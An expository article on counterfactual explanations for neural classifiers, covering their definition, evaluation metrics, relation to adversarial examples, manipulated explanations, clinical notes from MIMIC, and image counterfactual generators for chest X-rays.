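# Counterfactual explanations for neural classifiers and their use on clinical text

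## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation explains a classifier's decision by showing a small change to the input that would have produced a different decision. Suppose a hospital runs a classifier over its doctors' notes, and it labels one patient's note "high risk" of death within thirty days. The note mentions heart failure, swollen legs and a heart rate of 120. Someone changes only the 120 to 80 and runs the classifier again, and it labels the note "low risk". The altered note is a counterfactual. Comparing it with the original shows what could have been different for the classifier to put this patient in the low-risk group.

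A counterfactual explanation can be found without looking inside the classifier, which is much of the method's appeal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, were concerned with people whom an automated system turns down. In their opening example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and says that £45,000 would have been enough. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, credit that paper with the idea. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, trace it to a 2014 article in which Martens and Provost explained a document's label by finding words whose removal would change it. (Provost co-wrote both papers.) The idea was therefore applied to text early, though many of the 39 papers that Verma and colleagues reviewed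 deal with tables or images.

### Scores, boundaries and tokens

A neural classifier is a long chain of arithmetic. A list of numbers goes in, the network combines them using weights that it acquired in training, and a score comes out for each possible label. With only two labels a single score $s$ will do, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. If the classifier answers "high risk" whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5, the inputs with a score of exactly 0 form the decision boundary, where the label switches. The gradient of the score is a list of the rates at which the score rises as each input number rises. Moving the input against the gradient therefore lowers the score fastest.

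Before the network can process a note, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the token inside the network. The network computes with these embeddings, and they have gradients too, but a small change to the embedding of "severe" seldom produces the embedding of another word. This is one reason text is harder to work with than images.

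### The nearest input with another label

Write $x$ for the original input, $f$ for the classifier, $y'$ for the target label and $d$ for some measure of distance. The definition of Wachter and colleagues then comes to this: a counterfactual is the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Among all the inputs that get the target label, take the nearest. Labels jump from one value to another, which leaves a gradient nothing to work with, so in practice Wachter and colleagues solve a softer version with a penalty term:

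$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is the classifier's numerical output and $y'$ is the desired output. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving away from the original input. One solves for $x'$ with a small $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, one runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

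For example, let $a$ be a patient's emergency visits in the past year, $b$ the number of new prescriptions, and $2a + b - 3$ the score. A patient with two visits and one prescription, the input (2, 1), has a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. The boundary is the line $2a + b = 3$, and the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere. If $d$ is straight-line distance, the shortest path to the boundary runs directly against the gradient and reaches it at (1.2, 0.6), about 0.89 away. If $d$ is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest boundary point is (1, 1). Only $a$ changes, because reducing $a$ by one unit lowers the score by 2, while reducing $b$ by one unit lowers it by only 1. Both points are exactly on the boundary, so a slightly larger change in the same direction flips the label.

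The solution to the penalty version approaches the same point as $\lambda$ grows. With the squared straight-line distance and a target score of 0, $\lambda = 1$ gives roughly (1.33, 0.67), where the score is still 0.33 and the patient is still high risk. At $\lambda = 10$, the solution is about (1.22, 0.61) and the score is 0.04.

So one patient and one classifier yield two explanations, "somewhat fewer visits and prescriptions" and "one visit fewer", and the only thing that differs between them is a choice the analyst made about distance. (Nothing in the formula rules out 1.2 emergency visits, either.) The effect can be drastic. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, and looked for the nearest input with an average prediction. Under plain squared distance, with race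 restricted to its two coded values, one student's grade average went from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so changes to the grade average look cheap. Their remedy was to divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature usually varies, and to add up the results:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

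The same student then kept the 3.7, and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, as it did in the toy case, which makes the explanation easier to state. Wachter and colleagues used this distance with a network that scores diabetes risk from eight measurements. One of their explanations was that a woman's score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3.

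### Four ways to judge a counterfactual

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) applies the same definition to text: an edit turns a sequence of $N$ tokens into a sequence of $M$ tokens to which the classifier gives the target label. Researchers compare methods for finding such edits on several measures, whose names vary from paper to paper.

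Validity is the plainest. A counterfactual is valid if the classifier really does give it the target label, and the flip rate is the share of inputs for which a method manages this:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) = y'_i\right]$$

where $N$ now counts the inputs and the bracket is worth 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. Some papers count any change of label as a success. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, check for the target label when they generate a counterfactual, yet the formula they print for the flip rate counts every change. With two labels the versions agree. With the four news topics on which they also test, a text could move to the wrong topic and still score.

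Minimality is how little the counterfactual differs from the original. The usual yardstick for text is the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, over the length of the original:

$$\text{normalised edit distance} = \frac{\mathrm{lev}(x, x')}{|x|}$$

Changing "Patient reports severe chest pain at rest" to "Patient reports no chest pain at rest" takes one substitution in seven words, which gives a normalized edit distance of 0.14. Ross and colleagues give the range of this measure as 0 to 1, but a rewrite much longer than the original can score above 1. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports an average of 1.54 for news items rewritten by a small Llama 3 model. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026)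 keep the value from exceeding 1 by dividing by the length of the longer text, then subtract the result from 1 so that higher means closer. These differences make figures from different papers hard to compare. Edit distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning, so the chest pain example scores only 0.14 even though the edit reverses the finding. Wang and colleagues instead compare embeddings of the two whole texts.

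Plausibility asks whether the changed input could occur in reality. *NICE* (2021), a paper on counterfactuals for tabular data, has the example of a loan applicant who should wait until the age of 140. Verma and colleagues express the requirement as an extra penalty for leaving the region where the training data lie. For text the common stand-in is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each token $t_i$ after the tokens before it:

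$$\mathrm{PPL}(x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

If each of the $n$ tokens had a probability of one in forty, the perplexity would be 40. Lower values mean more predictable text. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) uses the median perplexity under GPT-2, an older general-purpose language model, as its measure of plausibility. That may be good enough for film reviews, but a clinical note can be fluent and still record a temperature of 39.8 in a patient "without fever". For clinical text, plausibility therefore has to include medical consistency, which perplexity was not designed to detect.

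Faithfulness has no agreed formula. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. A faithful counterfactual should therefore show what the prediction depended on. They contrast faithfulness with "plausibility", which they use to mean how convincing people find an explanation, a different sense from the one above. They also warn against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would not need the explanation. Kalyvas and colleagues and *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* both measure faithfulness by the flip rate when a language model edits a text to change its own prediction. It is better to keep validity and faithfulness separate, because an edit can flip the label without changing what the original prediction depended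 on. Running the classifier once shows only whether the edit is valid.

### Counterfactuals and feature attribution

The main alternative to counterfactual explanation is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs nearby. SHAP averages the difference a feature makes when added to various combinations of the others. In the toy case, measured from a patient with no visits and no prescriptions, an attribution would assign 4 points to the two visits and 1 to the prescription. This correctly shows which feature contributes more, but it doesn't show that one fewer visit is enough to reach the boundary, or that removing the prescription would leave the score at 1 and the label unchanged.

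Fernández-Loría and colleagues illustrate this point with a refused credit application. If income and loan amount have the largest weights, the applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of them would be enough, or whether changing both would fail. Ross and colleagues object that highlighted words leave open what the alternative was. In their example, a question asks where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". The answer is not the bed because the pillow case is not in use, and it is not the laundry hamper because the pillow case is clean. Each alternative is ruled out by a different part of the question, which an edit aimed at a particular label can reflect but a single set of highlights cannot.

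*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found that feature rankings derived from counterfactuals differ a good deal from those of LIME and SHAP, which also differ from each other. It suggests that the methods capture different notions of necessity and sufficiency, so these differences don't make attribution wrong. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, make the counterfactual notion precise by proving that the existing distance-based methods they examine all give the same weak kind of reason, a change that is sufficient for this input when everything else in it is held fixed. In their example, a classifier chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading on a freezing day. Changing the hobby to skiing changes the output to the mountain, but on a mild day the classifier chooses the cinema for a skier too.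 Similarly, a change in heart rate that removes the high-risk label from one clinical note may not remove it from another.

### What the classifier would have said and what would have happened

Doctors already use counterfactuals to reason about patients. "Had she received the antibiotic a day earlier, she would have lived" is a claim about the patient's body, and supporting it takes a trial or a causal model of the disease. A counterfactual explanation of a classifier, such as "Had the note read 80, the classifier would have predicted low risk", is a claim about software. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that such an explanation is much easier to establish, because one can change the input and watch the output, but that it need not reveal anything about causes outside the system.

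In clinical notes, it is easy to confuse changing the prediction with changing the patient's outcome. Suppose that deleting the sentence "palliative care team consulted" changes a classifier's prediction from death to survival. The classifier has probably learned that doctors call that team for dying patients, and cancelling the consultation would not save the patient. Similarly, the insulin figure from the diabetes network describes the network's score and doesn't show whether lowering a woman's insulin would protect her. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are very hard to build and people can check or contest a decision without them. They acknowledge that a doctor choosing a treatment might want counterfactuals from a causal model.

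### Clinical notes and the MIMIC database

Clinical notes are the free text that doctors, nurses and other staff write while caring for patients. A discharge summary describes a hospital stay from the initial complaint to the final diagnoses. A radiology report states why the patient had a scan, what the radiologist saw and what it probably means. These notes are confidential, and much of the research on them relies on one collection, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

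*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth generation of the MIMIC database. Version 2.2 covers 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients between 2008 and 2019, with 73,181 stays in intensive care. Patients died in hospital in 2.1 per cent of all stays and 11.6 per cent of intensive care stays. Laboratory values, prescriptions, diagnosis codes and bedside measurements are stored in tables, and a separate module holds discharge summaries and radiology reports. *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality in cardiac surgery*, a study that used version 3.0, reports that this version extends to 2022 and covers 364,627 patients. The previous generation, MIMIC-III, dates from 2015 and holds data on more than 40,000 patients.

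Researchers get access to MIMIC after taking a course on research with human participants and signing an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone. Classifiers trained on MIMIC learn from edited versions of the doctors' notes. Software has replaced names and other identifying details with three underscores and shifted each patient's dates by a fixed amount, and the curators have removed the social history and discharge instructions from the summaries.

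## What a flipped prediction shows about a classifier's reasoning

Write the original input as $x = (x_S, x_R)$, where $S$ is the part that an edit changes and $R$ is everything else. The edited input is then $x' = (x'_S, x_R)$. Suppose the classifier gives the two inputs different labels:

$$f(x_S, x_R) \neq f(x'_S, x_R)$$

Two conclusions follow. The prediction depends on $S$ here, because $R$ is the same in both inputs and no rule that used $R$ alone could return two different labels. And this particular change to $S$ is enough to flip the label while the rest stays as it is. So if changing a heart rate from 120 to 80 turns "high risk" into "low risk", the classifier uses that number somehow. (The argument assumes a classifier that always returns the same label for the same input.)

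The heart rate may not be the main reason for the label, even though changing it flipped the prediction. Deleting "heart failure" might have flipped it too, and the same change to the heart rate may do nothing in another patient's note. An edit that fails to flip the label shows even less, because a larger change to the same part of the note might have flipped it. The flip also doesn't show that the classifier has learned anything about fast pulses. It may be responding to the token "120", which could also be a blood pressure. Testing this requires more edits, such as replacing "120" with "118" or using the word "tachycardic", which means having a fast heartbeat.

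### Identical answers from different networks

Suppose a classifier flags a note if it mentions exactly one of fever and antibiotics. One network might compute "at least one of them" and "both of them" and subtract the second from the first, while another might compute "fever without antibiotics" and "antibiotics without fever" and add them. Both networks give every note the same label. Counterfactuals depend only on these labels and on the distance between notes, which doesn't involve the classifier, so the two networks also have the same counterfactuals. Even a complete set of counterfactuals for every possible note would not show which network produced them.

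He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, proved a result of this kind for a pair of small networks. One has feedback loops between its four units and the other is a simple chain, yet at a fixed delay they give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. Differences in mechanism also arise without anyone designing them. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is weaker evidence than the constructed pair, because perfect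 accuracy on a task doesn't guarantee identical outputs on every possible input.

Examining a network's internal activity doesn't always show which algorithm it uses either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests two candidate algorithms against the internal activity of a small network trained on the "exactly one of two" function from the fever example. It finds perfect implementations of both.

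*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's internal steps. Edits to the input can only support claims about behavior. They show what a prediction depends on, which is one part of what people mean by a classifier's "reasoning", but they don't show how the network gets from the input to the label. Finding the internal steps requires recording or editing the network's internal representations.

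### Why one input has many counterfactuals

Every input on the far side of the decision boundary is a valid counterfactual, and which one is nearest depends on the distance measure. With text, several counterfactuals are often tied for nearest. If the vocabulary has 30,000 words, a 300-word note has about nine million variants that differ from it by one word, all at the same edit distance. If only one in a hundred thousand of these variants flips the label, the note has about 90 equally near counterfactuals.

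The choice among valid counterfactuals can matter a great deal. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 whose loan application fails. Five altered applications would succeed. The one with the fewest changed features raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. The nearest one, measured by straight-line distance on rescaled features, gives her an income of €26,000, a permanent job and one more year of age. Both are valid, but only the first would make anyone suspect discrimination.

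Demanding explanations with stronger guarantees does not always solve the problem, because some decisions have no such explanation. Amgoud and Cooper stated nine desirable properties of counterfactual methods as axioms and worked out which of them a method can satisfy together. One strong kind of explanation they considered is a necessary reason, a part of the input that cannot take any other value without changing the decision. Their example classifier uses the temperature and a friend's hobby to choose between the beach, the mountain and the cinema. For a climber on a hot day it chooses the beach, and "hot" is a necessary reason because any other temperature leads to the mountain or the cinema. For a reader on a freezing day it chooses the cinema, and there is no necessary reason because, whether the temperature, the hobby or both are changed, at least one alternative still leads to the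 cinema.

This example reflects a general limit. No method can always return an answer, build it from parts of the given input, and guarantee that any change to those parts alters the decision. Nor can a method always return an answer made up entirely of new values and guarantee that those values rule out the old decision wherever they occur. Amgoud and Cooper list seven such incompatible sets of axioms. They also prove that for every combination of axioms not excluded by these sets or by the logical links between the axioms, there is a method that satisfies it. A method that always returns an answer, stated purely as changes to the input, will therefore sometimes return changes that alter the decision only if the rest of the input stays fixed.

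The stronger guarantee, that every change to a feature would flip the prediction, is rarely possible for clinical notes. Changing a heart rate from 120 to 121 will hardly ever flip a prediction, so the heart rate is almost never a necessary reason in this sense, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. One finds it the same way as a counterfactual, by searching for a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. Wachter and colleagues noticed this in 2017 and called such an alteration "a counterfactual by a different name".

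Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the shortest straight-line step to the decision boundary is

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The DeepFool attack takes this step at each iteration. The method of Wachter and colleagues takes the same step if given a suitable penalty and a target score of 0. In the earlier toy example of emergency visits and prescriptions, an attacker would therefore have reached the same boundary point, (1.2, 0.6).

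Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on data about incomes, defendants and credit applicants. They measured how far an attack and a counterfactual method agreed on which features to change most. When both methods followed gradients, or both searched using a generator, the average rank correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00. Agreement was weaker between the two groups, such as 0.63 between DeepFool and a generator-based counterfactual method on a neural network that predicts income. All of this work concerns tabular data, and the equivalence proof for the gradient methods relies on a locally linear score. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) report in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based searches are also prone to produce adversarial examples for images.

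Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider them formally equivalent but semantically different, because people can make sense of a change in salary but not of a change in a few hundred scattered pixels. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. For example, a handwritten-digit classifier that is right about every image that has a right answer would have no adversarial examples, but one could still ask for a counterfactual to a 3 and get a similar-looking 9.

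I find this argument decisive against treating the two terms as synonyms, but the criterion is hard to apply to clinical notes.

Judging whether a flipped prediction is correct requires a true label, but an edited note describes a patient who never existed, so there is no recorded outcome to check. The judgment is easy only when the edit's effect on the patient's risk is obvious. For example, correcting a misspelled "pateint" may flip a mortality prediction, but it does not change the patient's risk of death.

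Freiesleben also explains why images produce so many of these cases. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and those of different classes lie far apart. So the nearest input with another label, though it often looks realistic, probably lies in a region the training data did not cover, where the classifier's output is unreliable.

Such a result may be a bad explanation, or a true explanation of a flawed classifier. Pawelczyk and colleagues lean towards attributing the problem to the search methods. They ask whether anyone wants counterfactuals to resemble adversarial examples, and how a decision maker could tell an explanation from an attack. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the classifier instead. During training they generate counterfactuals for the current classifier and penalize it when these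 differ from real examples of the target class. They also use the half-finished counterfactuals as adversarial examples to train the classifier to resist them. This reduced the implausibility of the counterfactuals by up to 90 per cent and made the classifiers more robust to attack.

The training result favors the second view. If retraining the classifier makes its counterfactuals more realistic, then the strange ones had revealed something true about the classifier before retraining. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a counterfactual meant to turn "not smiling" into "smiling". It left the mouth unchanged and made a watermark more opaque. The image is useless as a picture of a smile, but it suggests that the classifier has been using the watermark. Still, a real dependence can have almost no effect on predictions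 for ordinary inputs, and finding one like that tells a doctor little about how the classifier separates ordinary patients.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, tried to measure how often a classifier assigns a label in regions where no training example supports it. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example with the same label, without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a region cut off from all such examples. They worried that a doctor using a diagnostic tool could receive an explanation that corresponds to no existing medical case.

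They drew a ball around each test case, reaching as far as the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They sampled many points inside it, grouped neighboring points that had the other label, and then searched further out to see whether each group connected to a training example. Across four small datasets, between 29 and 81 per cent of the test cases had at least one isolated pocket nearby, meaning a group with no such connection. Many pockets were tiny. On average, the pockets held 0.05 per cent of the sampled counterfactuals for the iris flower data, but 26.6 per cent for data on repeat offenders.

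Laugel and colleagues then ran three published counterfactual methods on the cases where pockets held more than a quarter of the samples. Between 63 and 100 per cent of the resulting counterfactuals were justified, depending on the method and the dataset, so even in these cases most of them fell outside the pockets. The classifiers were random forests and a support vector machine with few input features, so the percentages can't be applied to neural networks that read text. The definition can't be applied directly either, because no continuous path leads from one word to another.

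### Explanations built to mislead

A classifier can also be trained to produce misleading counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) considered an auditor who checks whether two groups need equally large changes to get a favorable decision. The auditor's search starts from a person's data and follows the gradient to a local minimum, so its result depends on the shape of the classifier's score around the starting point. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks to exploit this dependence. When the search starts from the true data, it finds changes of similar size for both groups. If the classifier's owner first adds a small fixed shift to the favored group's data, the search finds a much smaller change for that group. In one example, the shift changed a man's age by half a year.

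The effect was largest on data about violent crime in American communities, with the search method of Wachter and colleagues. The average distance from an input to its counterfactual was 35.68 for mostly black communities and 35.31 for the others, so the classifier looked fair. After the shift, the distance for the others fell to 1.76, about a twentieth of what it had been. Across two datasets and four search methods, the shift reduced the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1. Test accuracy in the crime example was 80.9 per cent, against 81.2 for an ordinary network, so accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

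The counterfactuals that require large changes in this scheme do flip the label, but they aren't the nearest ones that do, and a gradient search doesn't guarantee finding the nearest. Starting the search from a randomly perturbed point reduced the advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, but accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent. Smaller networks and searches over fewer features were also harder to exploit.

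Later work shows that a provider can cheat without specially training the classifier, by generating many honest counterfactuals and showing only the convenient ones. Hinns and colleagues compared searches that could change any feature with searches that had to leave sensitive features such as sex alone. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted searches needed fewer changes on average, even though they had fewer features to choose from. This can happen because the search stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds, and a restriction can steer it away from pointless changes. In another example, an auditor with the full code checked ten explanations and found nothing wrong, but checking a hundred would have exposed eight cases in which the stated rule would have selected a different explanation. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standardized and reproducible procedures over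 attempts to detect selection afterwards. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes from proofs about explanations in general that an unfair model can keep looking fair as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced after the fact and doesn't inspect the model itself.

### Three demands of faithfulness

These problems suggest three increasingly strict requirements for a counterfactual. The edit must flip the actual classifier's prediction, every changed part must matter to the flip, and the result must be the kind of input the classifier was built for.

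A flip is easy to check by running the edited text through the classifier itself. Testing the edit on a simpler substitute model is not enough, and neither is a statement from the generator that its edit worked, even when a language model is explaining its own prediction.

An edit that really flips a classifier's prediction can still include changes that had no effect. Freiesleben describes two altered loan applications that both succeed and differ only in the applicant's gender. Someone who sees only the one with the changed gender will think that gender mattered, although the application succeeds without that change. Restoring each changed part in turn and running the classifier again shows whether the flip depends on that change.

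An invented note describes a patient with a heart rate of 120 and severe breathlessness, whose daughter is at the bedside. A generator changes 120 to 80, "severe" to "mild" and "daughter" to "son". The classifier predicts "high risk" when the score is above 0.

| Version of the note | Score | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 0.80 | High risk |
| All three changes | −0.6 | 0.35 | Low risk |
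| Heart rate back to 120 | 0.6 | 0.65 | High risk |
| "Mild" back to "severe" | 0.2 | 0.55 | High risk |
| "Son" back to "daughter" | −0.6 | 0.35 | Low risk |

The edit needs both the new heart rate and the milder breathlessness, since undoing either one returns the label to "high risk". The change from daughter to son is unnecessary and should be removed. If a doctor had seen the generator's full edit, she might have suspected that the classifier treats sons and daughters differently.

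Testing one part at a time can miss changes that are each enough to flip the prediction. Suppose that in another classifier the new heart rate lowers the score by 1.8 and the milder breathlessness lowers it by 1.6, so together they take it from 1.4 to −2.0. Putting back the original heart rate gives −0.2 and putting back "severe" gives −0.4. The label stays "low risk" both times, so neither change seems to matter, even though either is enough alone. The solution is to leave a part in its original state whenever the flip survives without it, then test the remaining parts again. The order of testing then decides which of two correct explanations one gets, because starting with the heart rate leaves only the breathlessness in the edit, and vice versa. Scoring every combination finds both, which is easy with three changed parts (eight combinations) but harder with ten (1,024).

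The requirement that the input be suitable is the hardest to make precise. A classifier of clinical notes is built for notes that a doctor might write about one patient. An edit that changes the heart rate to 80 but leaves "tachycardic" in the next sentence may flip the label and pass the reverting test. That flip shows how the classifier handles a contradiction, but little about how it separates ordinary high-risk notes from ordinary low-risk ones. The reverting test can also create contradictions by restoring only one of two statements that belong together, so such statements should count as a single part of the edit.

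People's own idea of realism can also be the wrong standard for counterfactuals. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) calls a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the target class, even where the model has learned something odd. A generator that produces only realistic inputs can hide such oddities. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) criticize image methods that use separate encoders and generators because their results need not reflect the classifier's own decision boundary. But when they penalized their own generator for departing from the original image, it began to add imperceptible noise that changed the label, and they had to use a different penalty.

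## How counterfactual images are made and tested

Chowdhury and colleagues had to stop their generator from adding imperceptible noise. A direct search over pixels usually finds the same kind of noise. Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, a score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. Suppose also that brightening any one pixel by one of 256 shades of gray changes the score by only 0.0001, up for some pixels and down for others. Shifting every pixel by one shade in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by about 5, which flips the label without any visible change to the image. Darkening a patch of 1,000 pixels by 50 shades could lower the score just as much and would be plainly visible, but the result is seven times as far from the original in straight-line distance, so a search for the nearest counterfactual returns the noise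 instead.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, describe their aim as the exact opposite of an adversarial attack. Like most later work, they restrict the search to images that a generator can produce. A generator trained on real X-rays can widen a heart or cloud a lung, but it can't easily produce one particular pattern of one-shade changes across 50,000 pixels. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, express this as an added requirement that the counterfactual belong to the set of realistic images. Nobody can define that set explicitly, so in practice it consists of the images the generator has learned to produce, and the generator's mistakes about real images can become part of the explanation.

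### Shifting the code of an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $E$ compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called a code, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from the code. Cohen and colleagues trained an autoencoder on four collections of chest X-rays. Its code has 4,608 numbers, about one for every eleven pixels. They trained it separately from the classifiers they wanted to explain, so the same autoencoder works with any existing classifier that has gradients.

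Their method, Latent Shift, encodes the scan to get $z = E(x)$, decodes it again and runs the classifier on the result. It then computes how the classifier's output changes with each number in the code, moves the code along that gradient by an amount $\lambda$, and decodes the new code:

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda \, \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

A positive $\lambda$ exaggerates the features that raise the prediction, and a negative one removes them. In a simplified autoencoder, one number in the code might set the width of the heart and another the haziness of the lungs. If a scan's code is (3, 1) and the gradient of the "enlarged heart" output is (0.2, 0.05), then $\lambda = -5$ changes the code to (2, 0.75), which decodes to a noticeably narrower heart and slightly clearer lungs. The method uses the gradient at the original code for every $\lambda$,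 so all the shifted codes lie on one straight line. Cohen and colleagues join the decoded images into a short looping video.

They choose the range of $\lambda$ so that the prediction falls by 30 per cent at one end and rises by 5 per cent at the other. A prediction of 0.9 would still be above 0.5 after that fall, so the last frame isn't always a valid counterfactual.

With a large code, the changes were spotty and didn't clearly alter the disease. A smaller code made the heart visibly grow and shrink, though one that was too small lost details such as the ribs. Yet the larger codes agreed better with the areas that experts had marked on the scans, which made Cohen and colleagues doubt that such agreement measures the quality of an explanation.

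Compression alone also changes the classifier's predictions. Cohen and colleagues encoded and decoded X-rays, 500 at a time, without changing the codes. The predictions fell by an average of 0.12 for scans with the disease in question and 0.04 for scans without it. For patients with an enlarged heart, one classifier's average prediction of that condition fell from 0.70 to 0.50. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that the classifier used, and a video made entirely of reconstructions can't show what that information was.

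### Adversarially trained generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained together. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *Explaining the black-box smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2023) used a GAN to explain a classifier of chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. This dataset, a companion to the MIMIC database, contains 377,000 images from 65,000 patients.

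Their generator takes a scan $x$ and a desired probability $c$, and returns an altered scan $x_c$. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 in steps gives a series of images in which the disease gradually appears. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\lambda_{\text{GAN}} L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}}$$

The adversarial loss $L_{\text{GAN}}$ encourages realistic images. The discriminator assesses whether $x_c$ looks like a real X-ray and whether it matches $c$. It learns to judge the match from real scans that the classifier has sorted into ten probability bands.

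The classifier loss $L_f$ makes the image depend on the classifier under study. Its main term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the classifier's actual output on $x_c$ and the requested $c$. If the request is 0.9 and the classifier returns 0.6, the divergence is about 0.31. It is zero when the two agree.

The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ is there to keep the patient recognizable. Requesting the probability that a scan already has should return the same scan, and so should changing a scan and then changing it back. For a scan $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$, the loss is

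$$L_{\text{rec}}(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{S_j(x) \odot \lVert x - x' \rVert_1}{\sum S_j(x)} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(O(x) \,\Vert\, O(x')\big)$$

$S_j$ marks the pixels of region $j$, such as the heart or the lungs. Dividing by the region's size keeps large regions from outweighing small ones. $O$ is a detector for pacemakers and other hardware, which GANs tend to erase because few training images contain them.

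Singla and colleagues counted a counterfactual as successful only if it moved the prediction by more than 0.8. Their success rates were 91 per cent for an enlarged heart, 97 per cent for fluid around the lungs and 98 per cent for fluid in the lungs. The detector found a pacemaker in only 52 per cent of the altered images whose originals had one, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary pixel-by-pixel loss. The detector's accuracy was 80 per cent, so it may have missed some pacemakers that were still there.

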